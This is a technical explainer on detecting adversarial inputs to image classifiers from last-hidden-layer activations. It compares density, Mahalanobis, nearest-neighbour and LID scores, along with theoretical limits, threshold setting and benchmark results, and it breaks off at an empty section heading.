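# Last hidden layer activations as signals of adversarial robustness in deep networks

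## What the last hidden layer is and what it could reveal

The last hidden layer of a neural network is the layer just before its output. A classifier, which sorts inputs such as photographs into a fixed set of classes, computes its answer only from this layer's activations, which are its final summary of the input. Small, deliberate changes to an input can make a classifier give the wrong answer, and since 2017 researchers have asked whether these activations can reveal such changes. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, measured how densely the training data cluster around an input's last-layer activations, and treated inputs in sparse regions as suspicious. Many variants followed. If the idea works, the owner of a classifier can detect altered inputs with little extra computation, because the network already computes these activations.

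### From an input to a class

Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant to each result and, in most cases, applies a simple nonlinear function. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer's outputs are called its activations. The activations of the last hidden layer on an input x form a list of numbers called the feature vector, written h(x). In ResNet-18, a common image classifier, this vector has 512 entries.

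The output layer is a linear map:

z = W h(x) + b

The matrix W has one row per class and one column per feature, and b holds one constant per class. Each entry of z is a class score, called a logit, equal to a weighted sum of the features plus the constant for that class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j). For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts the class with the largest logit.

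Because this last step is linear, the boundaries between classes are flat in the space of h(x), even if they are complicated in pixel space. Training has to separate the classes before the output layer, so the h(x) of an ordinary dog picture tends to lie near those of other dog pictures. An input that the network labels "dog" but whose h(x) lies elsewhere is worth checking.

### Adversarial inputs and four ways to make them

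An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately changed, usually slightly, so that the model gets it wrong. A clean input has not been altered to mislead the model. In the best-known example, adding faint noise to a photograph of a panda makes the classifier GoogLeNet label it "gibbon" with high confidence, though a human sees no difference.

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formal definition of an adversarial example as an input x′ whose distance from the original x is below a limit ε and whose predicted label is different. Three distance measures are common. L0 counts the pixels that differ, L2 is straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value. For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, a popular limit is an L∞ distance of 8/255, which means no value may change by more than 8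 of the 255 brightness steps. An attack is targeted if the attacker picks the wrong label in advance, and untargeted if any wrong label will do.

The simplest relevant attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It tries to increase the loss, which training minimizes and which is large when the classifier does badly on the true label y. The attacker computes whether increasing or decreasing each pixel would raise the loss, then moves every pixel by ε in that direction at once: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y)). The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and clips the result after each one to keep every pixel within ε of its original value. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is essentially the same procedure, with the clipping described as a projection back onto the set of permitted inputs.

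The other two attacks look for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for the x′ that minimises ‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′), where ℓ measures how far the target class's logit falls below the highest logit of any other class. A constant κ sets the margin by which the target logit must exceed the others, and the attacker finds a suitable c by binary search. DeepFool treats the class boundaries as flat near the current point, steps to the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes. Wiyatno and colleagues report that DeepFool's changes were about five times smaller than those of FGSM on two standard sets of small images.

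These attacks differ in where they stop as well as in efficiency. DeepFool stops just across a decision boundary, while Carlini and Wagner's attack with a large κ ends well inside the wrong class. BIM can do either, and Feinman and colleagues ran one version that stopped at the first wrong label and another that continued far past it. There is no obvious reason to expect all of these attacks to leave the feature vector h(x) in the same kind of place.

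### Detectors, error rates and what the attacker knows

A detector accepts or rejects an input. The detectors here compute a suspicion score from the activations and reject the input if the score exceeds a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it rejects. Lowering the threshold raises both. A builder who can tolerate a 5% false positive rate sets the threshold at the score that 5% of clean inputs exceed, then reports the true positive rate at that threshold.

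To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. It is the probability that a random adversarial input gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. However, the AUROC can hide poor performance at the thresholds that matter in practice. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) tested its own detector, a second network that checks the first, on photographs of house numbers. Against one attack, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.715, but at a false positive rate of 5% it caught only 2.4% of the adversarial inputs, fewer than a rule that rejects one input in twenty at random. Most of the separation came at thresholds where the false positive rate was too high for practical use. For this reason, careful papers also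 report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1% or 5%.

The choice of clean inputs also matters, because a detector could do well merely by reacting to any noise. To control for this, Feinman and colleagues included images with random noise, about as large as the adversarial change, among the inputs the detector should accept.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. An unaware attacker targets the classifier without considering the detector, while an aware attacker knows the detector and tries to fool both. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017), following earlier work by Biggio and colleagues, calls these zero-knowledge and perfect-knowledge adversaries. It also describes an intermediate attacker who knows what kind of detector is in place but has no access to the trained one. This attacker can build a substitute, attack that, and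 hope the attack also works on the real detector. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies the aware attacker's attacks as "white-box", meaning that the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and explains that this assumption is used to test a system against the worst case.

### Directions that the logits ignore

The features h(x) can contain information that is lost in the logits and probabilities. With 512 features and 10 classes, the weight matrix W has 10 rows, so its rank (the number of independent directions it can respond to) is at most 10. The remaining directions form its null space, which has dimension 512 minus the rank, or at least 502. Any feature vector can be written as h = u + v, where v lies in the null space. Since W v = 0, the logits depend only on u. Two inputs whose features differ only in v therefore get the same logits, probabilities and label, however large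 the difference. The softmax loses one more degree of freedom, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Several groups have built on this in out-of-distribution detection, the related problem of spotting inputs of a kind absent from the training data, such as a picture of fabric shown to a classifier of animals. *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* (2020) points out that a layer with fewer outputs than inputs cannot distinguish two inputs that differ only in its null space. *FEVER-OOD* (2024) applies this to detectors that work from the logits. If an outlier's features differ from those of a normal input only within the final layer's null space, both get the same score, so no such detector can tell them apart.

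In *ViM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) took an image classifier with a thousand classes and measured what share of the length of each input's feature vector lay outside the null space. This score alone distinguished pictures of textures from normal inputs with an AUROC of 0.955, better than the methods they tried that used only logits or probabilities. Feature-only scores did less well on unfamiliar photographs of plants and animals. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the scores ignoring which class the input most resembles. They also cite an earlier demonstration that one can alter an image drastically while keeping the change in its features within the null space. The altered image looks like nothing in the training data, but the classifier stays as confident as before.

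None of these inputs is adversarial in the sense defined above, so the result shows that the extra directions can carry information, but not whether attacks disturb them. There is reason to expect that they often do. The gradient of the usual loss with respect to the features is Wᵀ(p − y), where p is the vector of probabilities and y has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. This vector lies entirely in the ten or fewer directions that W responds to, so an attacker who follows the gradient is trying to move h(x) only in those directions. But the attacker edits pixels, and a pixel change that moves h(x) in the desired direction will generally move it in others too. FGSM, PGD and the standard Carlini–Wagner objective do not limit these side effects, but an attacker can add a term to the objective that suppresses them.

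Feinman and colleagues reached the same expectation by different reasoning. A common view is that natural images fill only a thin, curved surface (a manifold) within the space of all possible pixel values. A change that flips the label without changing what a human sees is not a natural variation, so they assumed that it pushes the image off that surface. They distinguished three cases. An adversarial input may lie far from the surface of the class the network assigns it, and its features should then make it detectable. It may lie close to that surface but far from any class boundary, or close to both. Distance in the feature space is little help in the last two cases, so their original proposal paired it with a separate measure of the network's uncertainty.

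*Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) stresses that networks computing the same function can have different hidden activations, depending on their weights. For example, doubling the output of one ReLU unit and halving its outgoing weights changes the distances between feature vectors but not the function the network computes. "Far from the clean data" therefore has meaning only relative to the spread of clean data in the same network, and a score that divides by that spread cancels this effect. A detector that reads a classifier's internal activations may also stop working when the classifier is replaced, which is the problem that motivated *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026).

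### A ceiling on every detector

Because of the null space, h(x) can contain more information than the output, but it cannot contain more than the input, since the network computes it from x. Any rule that rejects certain feature vectors also rejects the inputs that the network maps to them, so some detector that uses the raw pixels could match any detector that uses h(x).

Let P be the distribution of h(x) over clean inputs and Q its distribution over adversarial inputs. The total variation distance (TV) measures how much P and Q differ. For any region R of the feature space, Q(R) − P(R) is the share of adversarial inputs that fall in R minus the share of clean inputs that do. TV is the largest such difference over all regions. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

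Now take equal numbers of clean and adversarial inputs and a detector that rejects everything in R. It is right on a share Q(R) of the adversarial inputs and on a share 1 − P(R) of the clean ones, so its accuracy is

½ Q(R) + ½ (1 − P(R)) = ½ (1 + Q(R) − P(R)).

The best possible choice of R makes the difference equal to TV, and the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2. The winning rule rejects a feature vector whenever it is likelier under Q than under P. Statisticians know this as Le Cam's lemma, and it turns up wherever people ask what a detector could do at best. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) applies it to machine-written text, and *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) to models that rank shares. The latter also uses the companion result, the data-processing inequality: passing data through a fixed function can never increase TV. Applied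 to a classifier, it gives a chain:

TV(probabilities) ≤ TV(logits) ≤ TV(features) ≤ TV(inputs).

Since Q(R) is the true positive rate and P(R) is the false positive rate, the true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV. With a TV of 0.5, no detector can be more than 75% accurate, and a detector that rejects 1% of clean inputs can catch at most 51% of the attacks. Integrating the limit on the true positive rate over all false positive rates gives a maximum AUROC of ½ + TV − TV²/2, or 0.875 in this example.

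By this reasoning, a detector with unlimited data and computing power would gain nothing from using h(x) instead of the pixels, but real detectors have limited amounts of both. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers in which the classes are thoroughly mixed, whereas h(x) is a shorter list in which training has already separated them. The argument for using the last hidden layer is that simple tools can find a difference more easily there.

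The formula also doesn't show that the attacker chooses Q but not P, which matters more for security. Suppose, for simplicity, that feature vectors are either typical or odd, and that 90% of clean inputs produce typical ones. Against an attack that produces typical features only 20% of the time, TV is 0.7, and a detector that rejects odd features is 85% accurate. If the attacker finds another method that produces typical features 80% of the time, TV drops to 0.1 and the best detector's accuracy drops to 55%, even though neither the detector nor the classifier has changed.

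Yao (2026), in *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?*, studied the related problem of verifying an image's origin when an attacker can choose any permitted edit. The paper proved that the largest gap any verifier can guarantee between its average score on genuine images and its average score on edited ones equals the smallest TV the attacker can reach with those edits. The argument carries over to adversarial inputs if the permitted edits are only those that stay within ε and flip the label. A builder would then want to know how close the attacker can bring Q to P. Testing against a fixed list of attacks cannot determine this, because it measures the TV of only those attacks, and the smallest reachable TV may be far lower.

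Attackers can target the features directly. Wiyatno and colleagues describe a method by Sabour and colleagues in which the attacker searches for a small change to an image that brings its hidden activations as close as possible to those of a chosen image from another class. The method worked on several large image classifiers. It does not match the whole distribution of clean features, but it shows that an attacker can manipulate h(x).

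### Three claims to keep apart

The claim that adversarial inputs "show up" in the last hidden layer can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

The most modest reading is that a signal exists against given attacks, meaning that a score computed from h(x) separates the outputs of chosen attacks on a classifier from clean inputs. Armenta tested this with AlexNet, an older image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. With the best of six off-the-shelf detectors for each of sixteen attacks, the last hidden layer gave an average AUROC of 0.918. By the limit above, an AUROC that high requires a TV of about 0.6 or more, so the features differ greatly between clean inputs and the outputs of those sixteen attacks, though the result covers only those attacks.

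A far stronger reading is that every adversarial input must have the signal in order to fool the network. Testing more attacks can make this more plausible but cannot prove it, and a single attack that fools the network without producing the signal refutes it. Carlini and Wagner examined ten detection methods from seven papers, defeated all of them, and concluded that the properties believed to be intrinsic to adversarial inputs were not.

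The owner of a system needs to know whether the signal remains reliable against an attacker who knows about it. In principle, the signal doesn't have to appear in every adversarial input, because inputs without it might exist but be too hard to find for any attacker with realistic resources. In practice, it is difficult to tell whether such inputs are that hard to find or the researcher's attack was weak, since the only evidence in either case would be a failed attack.

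Simple detectors failed badly when Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked them directly. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC of a score based on distance from the class means, scaled by the spread of the data, fell to 0.0055, and the detector accepted every adversarial input at its working threshold. An AUROC so far below chance means that the attacked images scored as more normal than unattacked ones, because the attack kept lowering the score after the images had already passed. The same score could therefore still separate the two groups easily if unusually low values were also treated as suspicious. A builder who added that check would catch this particular attack, but an attacker who learned of it could stop lowering the score sooner.

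## Computing a suspicion score from the activations

For every score in this section, the builder first runs the training images through the trained network once and stores each image's feature vector h(x) with its label. A new input is suspicious if its feature vector fits badly with this collection, and the scores differ in how they measure the fit. The compute and memory estimates below assume 50,000 training images in ten classes, as in CIFAR-10, and 512 features per image.

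### Kernel density within the predicted class

The density score that Feinman and colleagues proposed counts only training images of the class that the network has just predicted. If that class is t and X_t is the set of its training images, the density estimate is

K(x) = Σ exp(−‖h(x) − h(xᵢ)‖² / σ²), summed over all xᵢ in X_t.

Each training image contributes a number between 0 and 1, close to 1 if its features almost match those of the input and close to 0 if they are far away. A low total K(x) is suspicious, so the suspicion score is −log K(x). If the classes differ in size, dividing K(x) by the number of images in X_t keeps the largest classes from looking densest. The total includes only images from the predicted class because an attacked photograph of a cat, now labelled "dog", may still lie in a region full of cats, and the score should measure how far it lies from the dogs.

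In a small test on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Feinman and colleagues tracked the density over successive steps of the BIM attack. The density under the original class fell, the density under the wrong class rose, and the two curves usually crossed near the step where the predicted label changed. The attack therefore moved the features towards the wrong class, and the detector relies on them stopping short of the region where that class's features usually lie.

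The only setting is the bandwidth σ, which controls how far each training image's influence extends. If σ is very small, the nearest training image dominates the sum, and even clean inputs look abnormal when they fall in a gap between training points. If σ is very large, exp(−u/σ²) is close to 1 − u/σ², and the score ranks inputs by their distance from the class mean. The useful range depends on the scale of the features. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, found the best bandwidth to be 3.79 on MNIST, 0.26 on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on photographs of house numbers.

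Those three values came from a search for the bandwidth that detected the most adversarial inputs, so the tuning used attack examples even though the formula does not. Feinman and colleagues suggest choosing the σ that makes the training data most likely, which requires only clean data. The calculation has to leave each point out of its own sum, because otherwise the smallest bandwidth always gives the highest likelihood.

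Computing the score requires storing all 25.6 million feature values and comparing each new input with the 5,000 training images of its predicted class, which takes about 2.6 million multiplications per input. With σ = 0.26, a squared distance of 100 gives an exponent of about −1,480, and a computer rounds the exponential to zero. If every term rounds to zero, the logarithm is undefined, so the program should work with the exponents directly and factor out the largest one first.

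Feinman and colleagues' full detector also measures the network's uncertainty. They ran each input through the network 50 times, switching off random units each time, and measured how much the outputs varied. They then combined this variance with the density using logistic regression, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of its inputs. Training the classifier requires adversarial inputs, and the 50 runs take far more computation than the density calculation.

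### Mahalanobis distance from the class means

Plain distance gives a deviation of 1 the same weight in a direction where clean features vary by 10 as in one where they vary by 0.1. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured each deviation against the usual spread in its direction instead. They computed the mean feature vector μ_c of each class c and a single covariance matrix for all classes,

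Σ = (1/N) Σ_c Σ_{i in class c} (h(xᵢ) − μ_c)(h(xᵢ) − μ_c)ᵀ,

where N is the number of training images. This matrix describes how features spread around their own class mean. The suspicion score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest mean:

M(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c).

M(x) is the minimum over all classes, regardless of which one the network predicts. An image that the network classifies as "dog" but whose features lie near the cat mean therefore gets a low suspicion score, while the kernel density would give it a high one. To catch such mismatches, a detector can use the distance to the predicted class's mean, which is never smaller than M(x).

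Lee and colleagues justified the score by linking it to the softmax. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and all classes have the same covariance, Bayes' rule gives class probabilities of exactly the softmax form, with weights Σ⁻¹μ_c and a constant for each class. They inferred that the features of a softmax classifier might be roughly Gaussian. But the softmax form does not imply Gaussian features, because other feature distributions lead to the same probabilities.

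The derivation shows that the score includes information missing from the class probabilities. The term hᵀΣ⁻¹h, which grows as a feature vector moves away from the origin, is the same for every class, so it cancels out of the probabilities but remains in the Mahalanobis distance. A feature vector can therefore be far from all clean data even when the classifier is almost certain of its label.

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, doubted the assumption of equal covariances. An output layer compares directions more than positions, so the features of each class tend to stretch outwards from the origin, each along its own line, and no single covariance fits them all. To find out why the score works anyway, they wrote it in terms of the covariance matrix's eigenvectors, the independent directions along which the features vary:

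squared distance = Σᵢ yᵢ² / λᵢ.

Here yᵢ is the deviation along direction i and λᵢ is the variance of clean features in that direction. A deviation of 1 adds 0.01 to the total if the variance is 100, but adds 100 if the variance is 0.01. Small movements in directions where clean features hardly vary can therefore dominate the score.

On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a classifier that used only the nine directions of greatest variance reached 94.1% accuracy, the same as with all 512. The other 503 directions gave only 20.5%. But when Kamoi and Kobayashi split the Mahalanobis score in the same way, the part computed from the 503 low-variance directions detected unfamiliar images as well as the full score did. They also tried fitting a single Gaussian to all the data, without class labels, and it did nearly as well in most settings, including most tests on adversarial inputs. The score seems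 to work mainly because it detects changes in directions that the classifier barely uses, which fits the argument from the null space better than the argument from the softmax.

The basic score needs no adversarial inputs and has almost no settings to tune. Lee and colleagues' full method adds two steps. It first shifts every pixel by a small amount in the direction that brings the input closer to its nearest class mean, then combines the scores of several layers with weights from a logistic regression. They tuned the size of the shift and the weights on adversarial inputs.

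The ten means and the matrix require storing only about 267,000 numbers. Scoring takes a similar number of multiplications per input, although the pixel shift adds a gradient calculation and another pass through the network. Inverting Σ is more delicate, because the inverse doesn't exist if a unit outputs zero on every training image or if there are too few images. The usual fix is to add a small constant to each diagonal entry of Σ, but this reduces the weight of the low-variance directions that Kamoi and Kobayashi found most useful, so the choice of constant matters.

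### Agreement among nearest neighbours

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, used the labels of nearby training images. For the last hidden layer alone, their measure is

α(x, j) = the number of the k nearest training images whose label is not j.

If the network classifies an image as a dog but 70 of its 75 nearest training images are cats, the training data give the prediction little support. The original method adds up these counts over all layers.

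To decide whether a count is unusually high, Papernot and McDaniel set aside some clean, labelled images and computed α for each of them with its true label. The p-value of label j for a new input is

p_j(x) = the share of these images whose α is at least α(x, j).

Their method predicts the label with the largest p-value and reports that p-value as the prediction's "credibility". They used k = 75 and set aside 750 images, or 850 for a traffic-sign dataset with 43 classes. Accuracy stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the original network's on all three datasets. To keep the existing classifier, a builder can compute the p-value of the classifier's predicted label and reject the input if it is below, say, 0.05.

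This requires no adversarial inputs, but the score is coarse when it uses a single layer. In a well-trained network, most clean images have only neighbours of their own class. Suppose 96% of the images set aside have no disagreeing neighbours (α = 0). An input with at least one disagreeing neighbour then has a p-value of at most 0.04, and an input with none has a p-value of 1. The builder can set a false positive rate of 4% or less, or reject every input, but can't choose 5% or 10%.

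An exact search compares each input with all 50,000 stored vectors, which takes about 25.6 million multiplications. Papernot and McDaniel reduced the number of comparisons by hashing similar vectors into the same bucket and searching only a few buckets. They measured closeness by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

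The score that Ma and colleagues proposed depends on how quickly the number of clean neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the radius of a circle multiplies its area by 2², and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 2³, so the growth rate reveals the dimension. For data, the share F(r) of clean points within distance r of the input takes the place of the volume. The local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, is the limit of r F′(r)/F(r) as r shrinks to zero. Given the distances r₁ ≤ … ≤ r_k to the k nearest clean points, the estimate is

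LID(x) = −1 / [ (1/k) Σᵢ log(rᵢ / r_k) ].

Four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a dimension estimate of 1.7. Neighbours at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give 12.5, because such similar distances are typical of a space of many dimensions, where most of a ball's volume lies near its surface. A high estimate makes an input suspicious. The formula in the supplement of Lee and colleagues' paper omits the reciprocal, so it ranks inputs in reverse order.

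Ma and colleagues expected adversarial inputs to have high LID values because an attacker can change every pixel independently, while clean data vary in far fewer ways. The change pushes the input off the surface on which its class lies, so its nearest neighbours come from several such surfaces, which together span more dimensions. To show the advantage of LID over density, they compared an adversarial point and a normal point with equal kernel densities and equal mean distances to their 50 nearest neighbours. The estimated LID was 4.36 for the adversarial point and 1.53 for the normal one.

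To save time, the search for neighbours was limited to a random batch of 100 clean images, with k set to 20 or 30. This takes about 51,000 multiplications per input, but with so few images, some of the neighbours are not really local. A random batch of 100 CIFAR-10 images contains about ten from each class, so the 20 nearest neighbours must include images from other classes. The estimate then depends heavily on how much closer an input is to its own class than to the rest. If ten neighbours are at distance 1 and ten at distance 10, the estimate is 0.9. If the first ten are at distance 5 instead, it is 2.9. The estimate may well be useful for detection, but it no longer measures dimension.

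The LID estimate also varies with the batch, so a builder should use the same batch for every input or average over several. Ma and colleagues found that batches of 1,000 could improve detection. Setting a threshold on one layer's LID requires only clean data. But Ma and colleagues computed the LID at every layer, trained a logistic regression on normal, noisy and adversarial inputs, and chose k by how well the detector caught attacks.

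### Three attacked points in two dimensions

With only two features, we can compare the scores by hand. Suppose class A has mean (4, 0) and class B has mean (0, 4), both with identity covariance, so the Mahalanobis distance equals the Euclidean distance. The network predicts A when the first coordinate is larger and B when the second is larger. An attacker starts with an input whose features are at the mean of A and wants the network to label it B.

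A weak attack stops just across the boundary, at the borderline point (1.9, 2.3). A stronger one reaches the central point (0.4, 4.9), well inside class B. The strongest overshoots to (0.2, 9). The squared distances to the mean of B are

- borderline: 1.9² + 1.7² = 6.50
- central: 0.4² + 0.9² = 0.97
- overshooting: 0.2² + 5² = 25.04

In two dimensions, the squared distance of a clean Gaussian point from its mean exceeds t with probability exp(−t/2). A false positive rate of 5% therefore requires a threshold of −2 ln 0.05 = 5.99. The detector rejects the borderline and overshooting points and accepts the central one. The suspicion score falls and then rises as the attack gets stronger, so results at one strength are a poor guide to results at others.

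The table also lists the other scores. The kernel densities (averaged over class B, with σ = 1) and the neighbour shares assume plentiful training data. The LID estimates are approximate and use k = 20 and a batch with 50 points from each class. The probabilities in the top row come from the softmax that matches these two Gaussians.

| | Borderline (1.9, 2.3) | Central (0.4, 4.9) | Overshooting (0.2, 9) |
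|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's probability for B | 0.83 | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 6.50 | 0.97 | 25.04 |
| Kernel density | 0.038 | 0.241 | 0.00008 |
| Nearest neighbours from A | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| LID estimate | about 3 | about 2 | about 6 |

The kernel density leads to the same decisions as the Mahalanobis distance, since 5% of clean B points have a density below 0.045. Neighbour agreement leads to different ones. It rejects the borderline point, because only about 0.5% of clean B points have so many neighbours from A, but it accepts the overshooting point, because that point's nearest neighbours all belong to B, even though they are far away. The LID makes the overshooting point stand out but gives a less clear result for the borderline point, because an estimate from 20 neighbours has a random error of more than a fifth.

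The central point lies where clean members of B lie, so there is no basis for rejecting it with any score. In a real network, the attacked features might still deviate in one of the hundreds of other directions, but this example has no extra directions. The single Gaussian without class labels does badly here for the same reason. It gives the borderline point a squared distance of only 0.03, because that point lies almost at the overall mean of the data.

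### Setting the threshold

If the 512 features were Gaussian, the 5% threshold for the squared Mahalanobis distance would be about 566. Real features are not Gaussian enough to rely on this value, so the builder should set the threshold from data other than the training images. Because Σ was computed from the training images, their average squared distance to their own class means is always exactly 512, however well or badly the network works on new images.

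To set the threshold, the builder computes suspicion scores for clean images that were not used to fit the network or the score, then sorts the scores. With 1,000 images and a target of rejecting 5% of clean inputs, the threshold is the 950th score from the bottom. Rejecting inputs by p-value, as Papernot and McDaniel do, amounts to the same procedure, since a p-value below 0.05 means the input scores higher than about 95% of these clean images.

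The threshold is an estimate. With 750 images and a target false positive rate of 5%, the actual rate has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, so it could easily be 4% or 6%. At a target of 1%, only seven or eight images lie above the threshold, and reducing the standard error to 0.1 points would take almost 10,000 images.

The images used to set the threshold also have to resemble what the system will receive, so they should include clean images that the network misclassifies. Ma and colleagues discarded such images before attacking the rest of the test set. This is sensible for studying attacks, since an attacker has no need to alter an image that the network already gets wrong, but it leaves out images that a deployed system will receive. Their CIFAR-10 network was 84.6% accurate. If a detector rejected 5% of the correctly classified images and 30% of the others, its overall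 false positive rate would be almost 9%.

A shared threshold can also reject clean inputs from some classes far more often than from others. Suppose in the two-dimensional example that class A has a variance of 1.5 in each direction and class B a variance of 0.5. Their shared covariance is still 1, so the threshold of 5.99 seems appropriate, but it rejects 13.6% of clean A points and only 0.25% of clean B points. Separate thresholds for each predicted class would correct this but would require more data. With 750 images divided among ten classes, each class has only 75, so a 5% threshold depends on the three or four highest scores.

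### How many alarms are real

A detector that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly rejects 5% of clean inputs sounds useful. Suppose that one input in 1,000 is an attack. Out of a million inputs, 1,000 are attacks and the detector catches 900 of them. It also rejects 5% of the 999,000 clean inputs, which makes 49,950 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

900 / (900 + 49,950) = 1.8%.

More than 98% of alarms are false because clean inputs are so much more common than attacks. Lowering the false positive rate to 1% raises the share of real alarms only to 8.3%, even if the detector catches 90% of attacks. The false positive rate would have to be about 0.09% for half the alarms to be real. A builder with 750 clean images cannot measure a rate that low, because on average fewer than one image would lie above the threshold.

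Whether this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. Taking a second photograph requires little effort from a user, so a system might tolerate asking for it once in every twenty inputs. Having a person review 50,850 inputs per million takes a lot of work, and a reviewer who finds nothing wrong in 98 cases out of 100 may stop looking carefully.

### Rescaling neurons without changing the network

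The scores also differ in how they depend on the scale of the hidden activations. As the earlier doubling example showed, rescaling a ReLU unit and adjusting its outgoing weights to compensate changes h(x) but not the function the network computes.

Tripling the first feature of the two-dimensional example in this way leaves the mean of B at (0, 4), but moves the borderline point to (5.7, 2.3) and the overshooting point to (0.6, 9). The squared Euclidean distance to the mean of B rises from 6.50 to 35.38 for the borderline point and from 25.04 to 25.36 for the overshooting point. The borderline point is now the more suspicious one, though the network's behaviour has not changed. No new threshold can undo this, because the order of the two points has reversed.

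The Mahalanobis distance stays the same if the builder computes the means and covariance again. The variance of the first feature is now 9, so the borderline point's squared distance is 5.7²/9 + 1.7² = 6.50, as before. The same holds for any invertible linear map T. The features become Th, the means become Tμ_c and the covariance becomes TΣTᵀ, so the squared distance is

(h − μ_c)ᵀ Tᵀ (TΣTᵀ)⁻¹ T (h − μ_c) = (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

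This requires the full covariance matrix. Adding a constant to the diagonal to make Σ invertible breaks the equality, because the constant's effect depends on the scale of the features.

Rescaling units by different factors changes the kernel density, the cosine neighbours and the Euclidean LID. If every unit has the same factor, the cosine neighbours stay the same because they depend on directions, and the LID stays the same because it depends on ratios of distances, but the kernel density needs a new bandwidth. Renumbering the units affects none of the scores. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation on clean data before computing these three scores cancels any rescaling of individual units.

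To test how strongly such changes affect standard comparisons of features, Armenta multiplied the units of three large image classifiers by random factors between 0 and 2 and compensated in the outgoing weights. A common similarity measure, which equals 1 for identical features, was between 0.90 and 0.94 for each network and its rescaled version. In practice, training methods that penalise large weights favour some scales over others, so the scales are not random. A Euclidean score can therefore work well on a particular network, but its bandwidth and threshold may not suit another network that behaves identically.

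Armenta also tried a matrix that describes how each logit depends on the input and does not change under this rescaling. In the AlexNet test described earlier, its average AUROC was only 0.798, compared with 0.918 for the last hidden layer, so independence from scale is not enough to make a good detector.

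## How well the scores separate clean inputs from ordinary attacks

With one exception, the attackers in this section don't know about the detector. This is the easiest test for a detector, and a score that fails it will probably also fail against an attacker who tries to avoid detection.

### Sixteen attacks on one small network

Armenta's AlexNet test is the broadest recent comparison of such scores. It applied six detectors to three descriptions of each CIFAR-10 image: the activations of the last hidden layer, the activations of all hidden layers joined into one list, and the matrix that describes how each logit depends on the input. Each detector learned from clean images alone, then scored clean images and images produced by sixteen attacks.

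Three of the detectors use the Mahalanobis distance, nearest-neighbour and kernel density scores described above. The other three are general tools for finding outliers. A Gaussian mixture model describes the clean data as several overlapping Gaussian clusters. A one-class SVM draws a boundary around most of the clean data. An isolation forest splits the data at random and treats a point as suspicious if only a few splits separate it from the rest. The table gives each detector's AUROC, averaged over the sixteen attacks.

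| Detector | Last hidden layer | All hidden layers | Logit matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.917 | 0.208 | 0.638 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.904 | 0.165 | 0.798 |
| Kernel density | 0.909 | 0.289 | 0.788 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.847 | 0.176 | 0.374 |
| Isolation forest | 0.853 | 0.175 | 0.518 |
| One-class SVM | 0.512 | 0.356 | 0.550 |

The last hidden layer did best with every detector except the one-class SVM, which was close to chance on both that layer and the logit matrix. The average of 0.918 quoted earlier comes from picking the best detector for each attack after seeing the results, which normally inflates the score. Here it made almost no difference, because the Mahalanobis distance alone averaged 0.917.

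The joined activations scored below 0.5 with every detector, so attacked images looked more normal than clean ones. Reversing the nearest-neighbour score would turn 0.165 into 0.835, but someone building a detector with only clean data has no reason to reverse it.

Armenta also reduced the features to their leading directions, those with the highest variance, before computing the Mahalanobis distance. With only 16 directions, the last hidden layer reached 0.925, slightly more than with all of them. The detector therefore did not need the low-variance directions against these sixteen attacks, although Kamoi and Kobayashi had found that those directions contributed most to detecting unfamiliar images.

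Lee and colleagues' full method, which combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers, averaged 0.937. It trains a separate logistic regression for each attack, so it needs examples of the attack it is meant to detect. Those examples improved its score by only 0.02.

If the scores of clean and attacked images followed Gaussian curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.917 would catch only about 62% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, and 36% at 1%. The comparison reports only AUROC, and its averages don't show how well the scores detected the hardest of the sixteen attacks. It also covers only one small, old network and tiny images. The individual result files no longer exist, so nobody can recompute the figures from them.

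### Density combined with uncertainty

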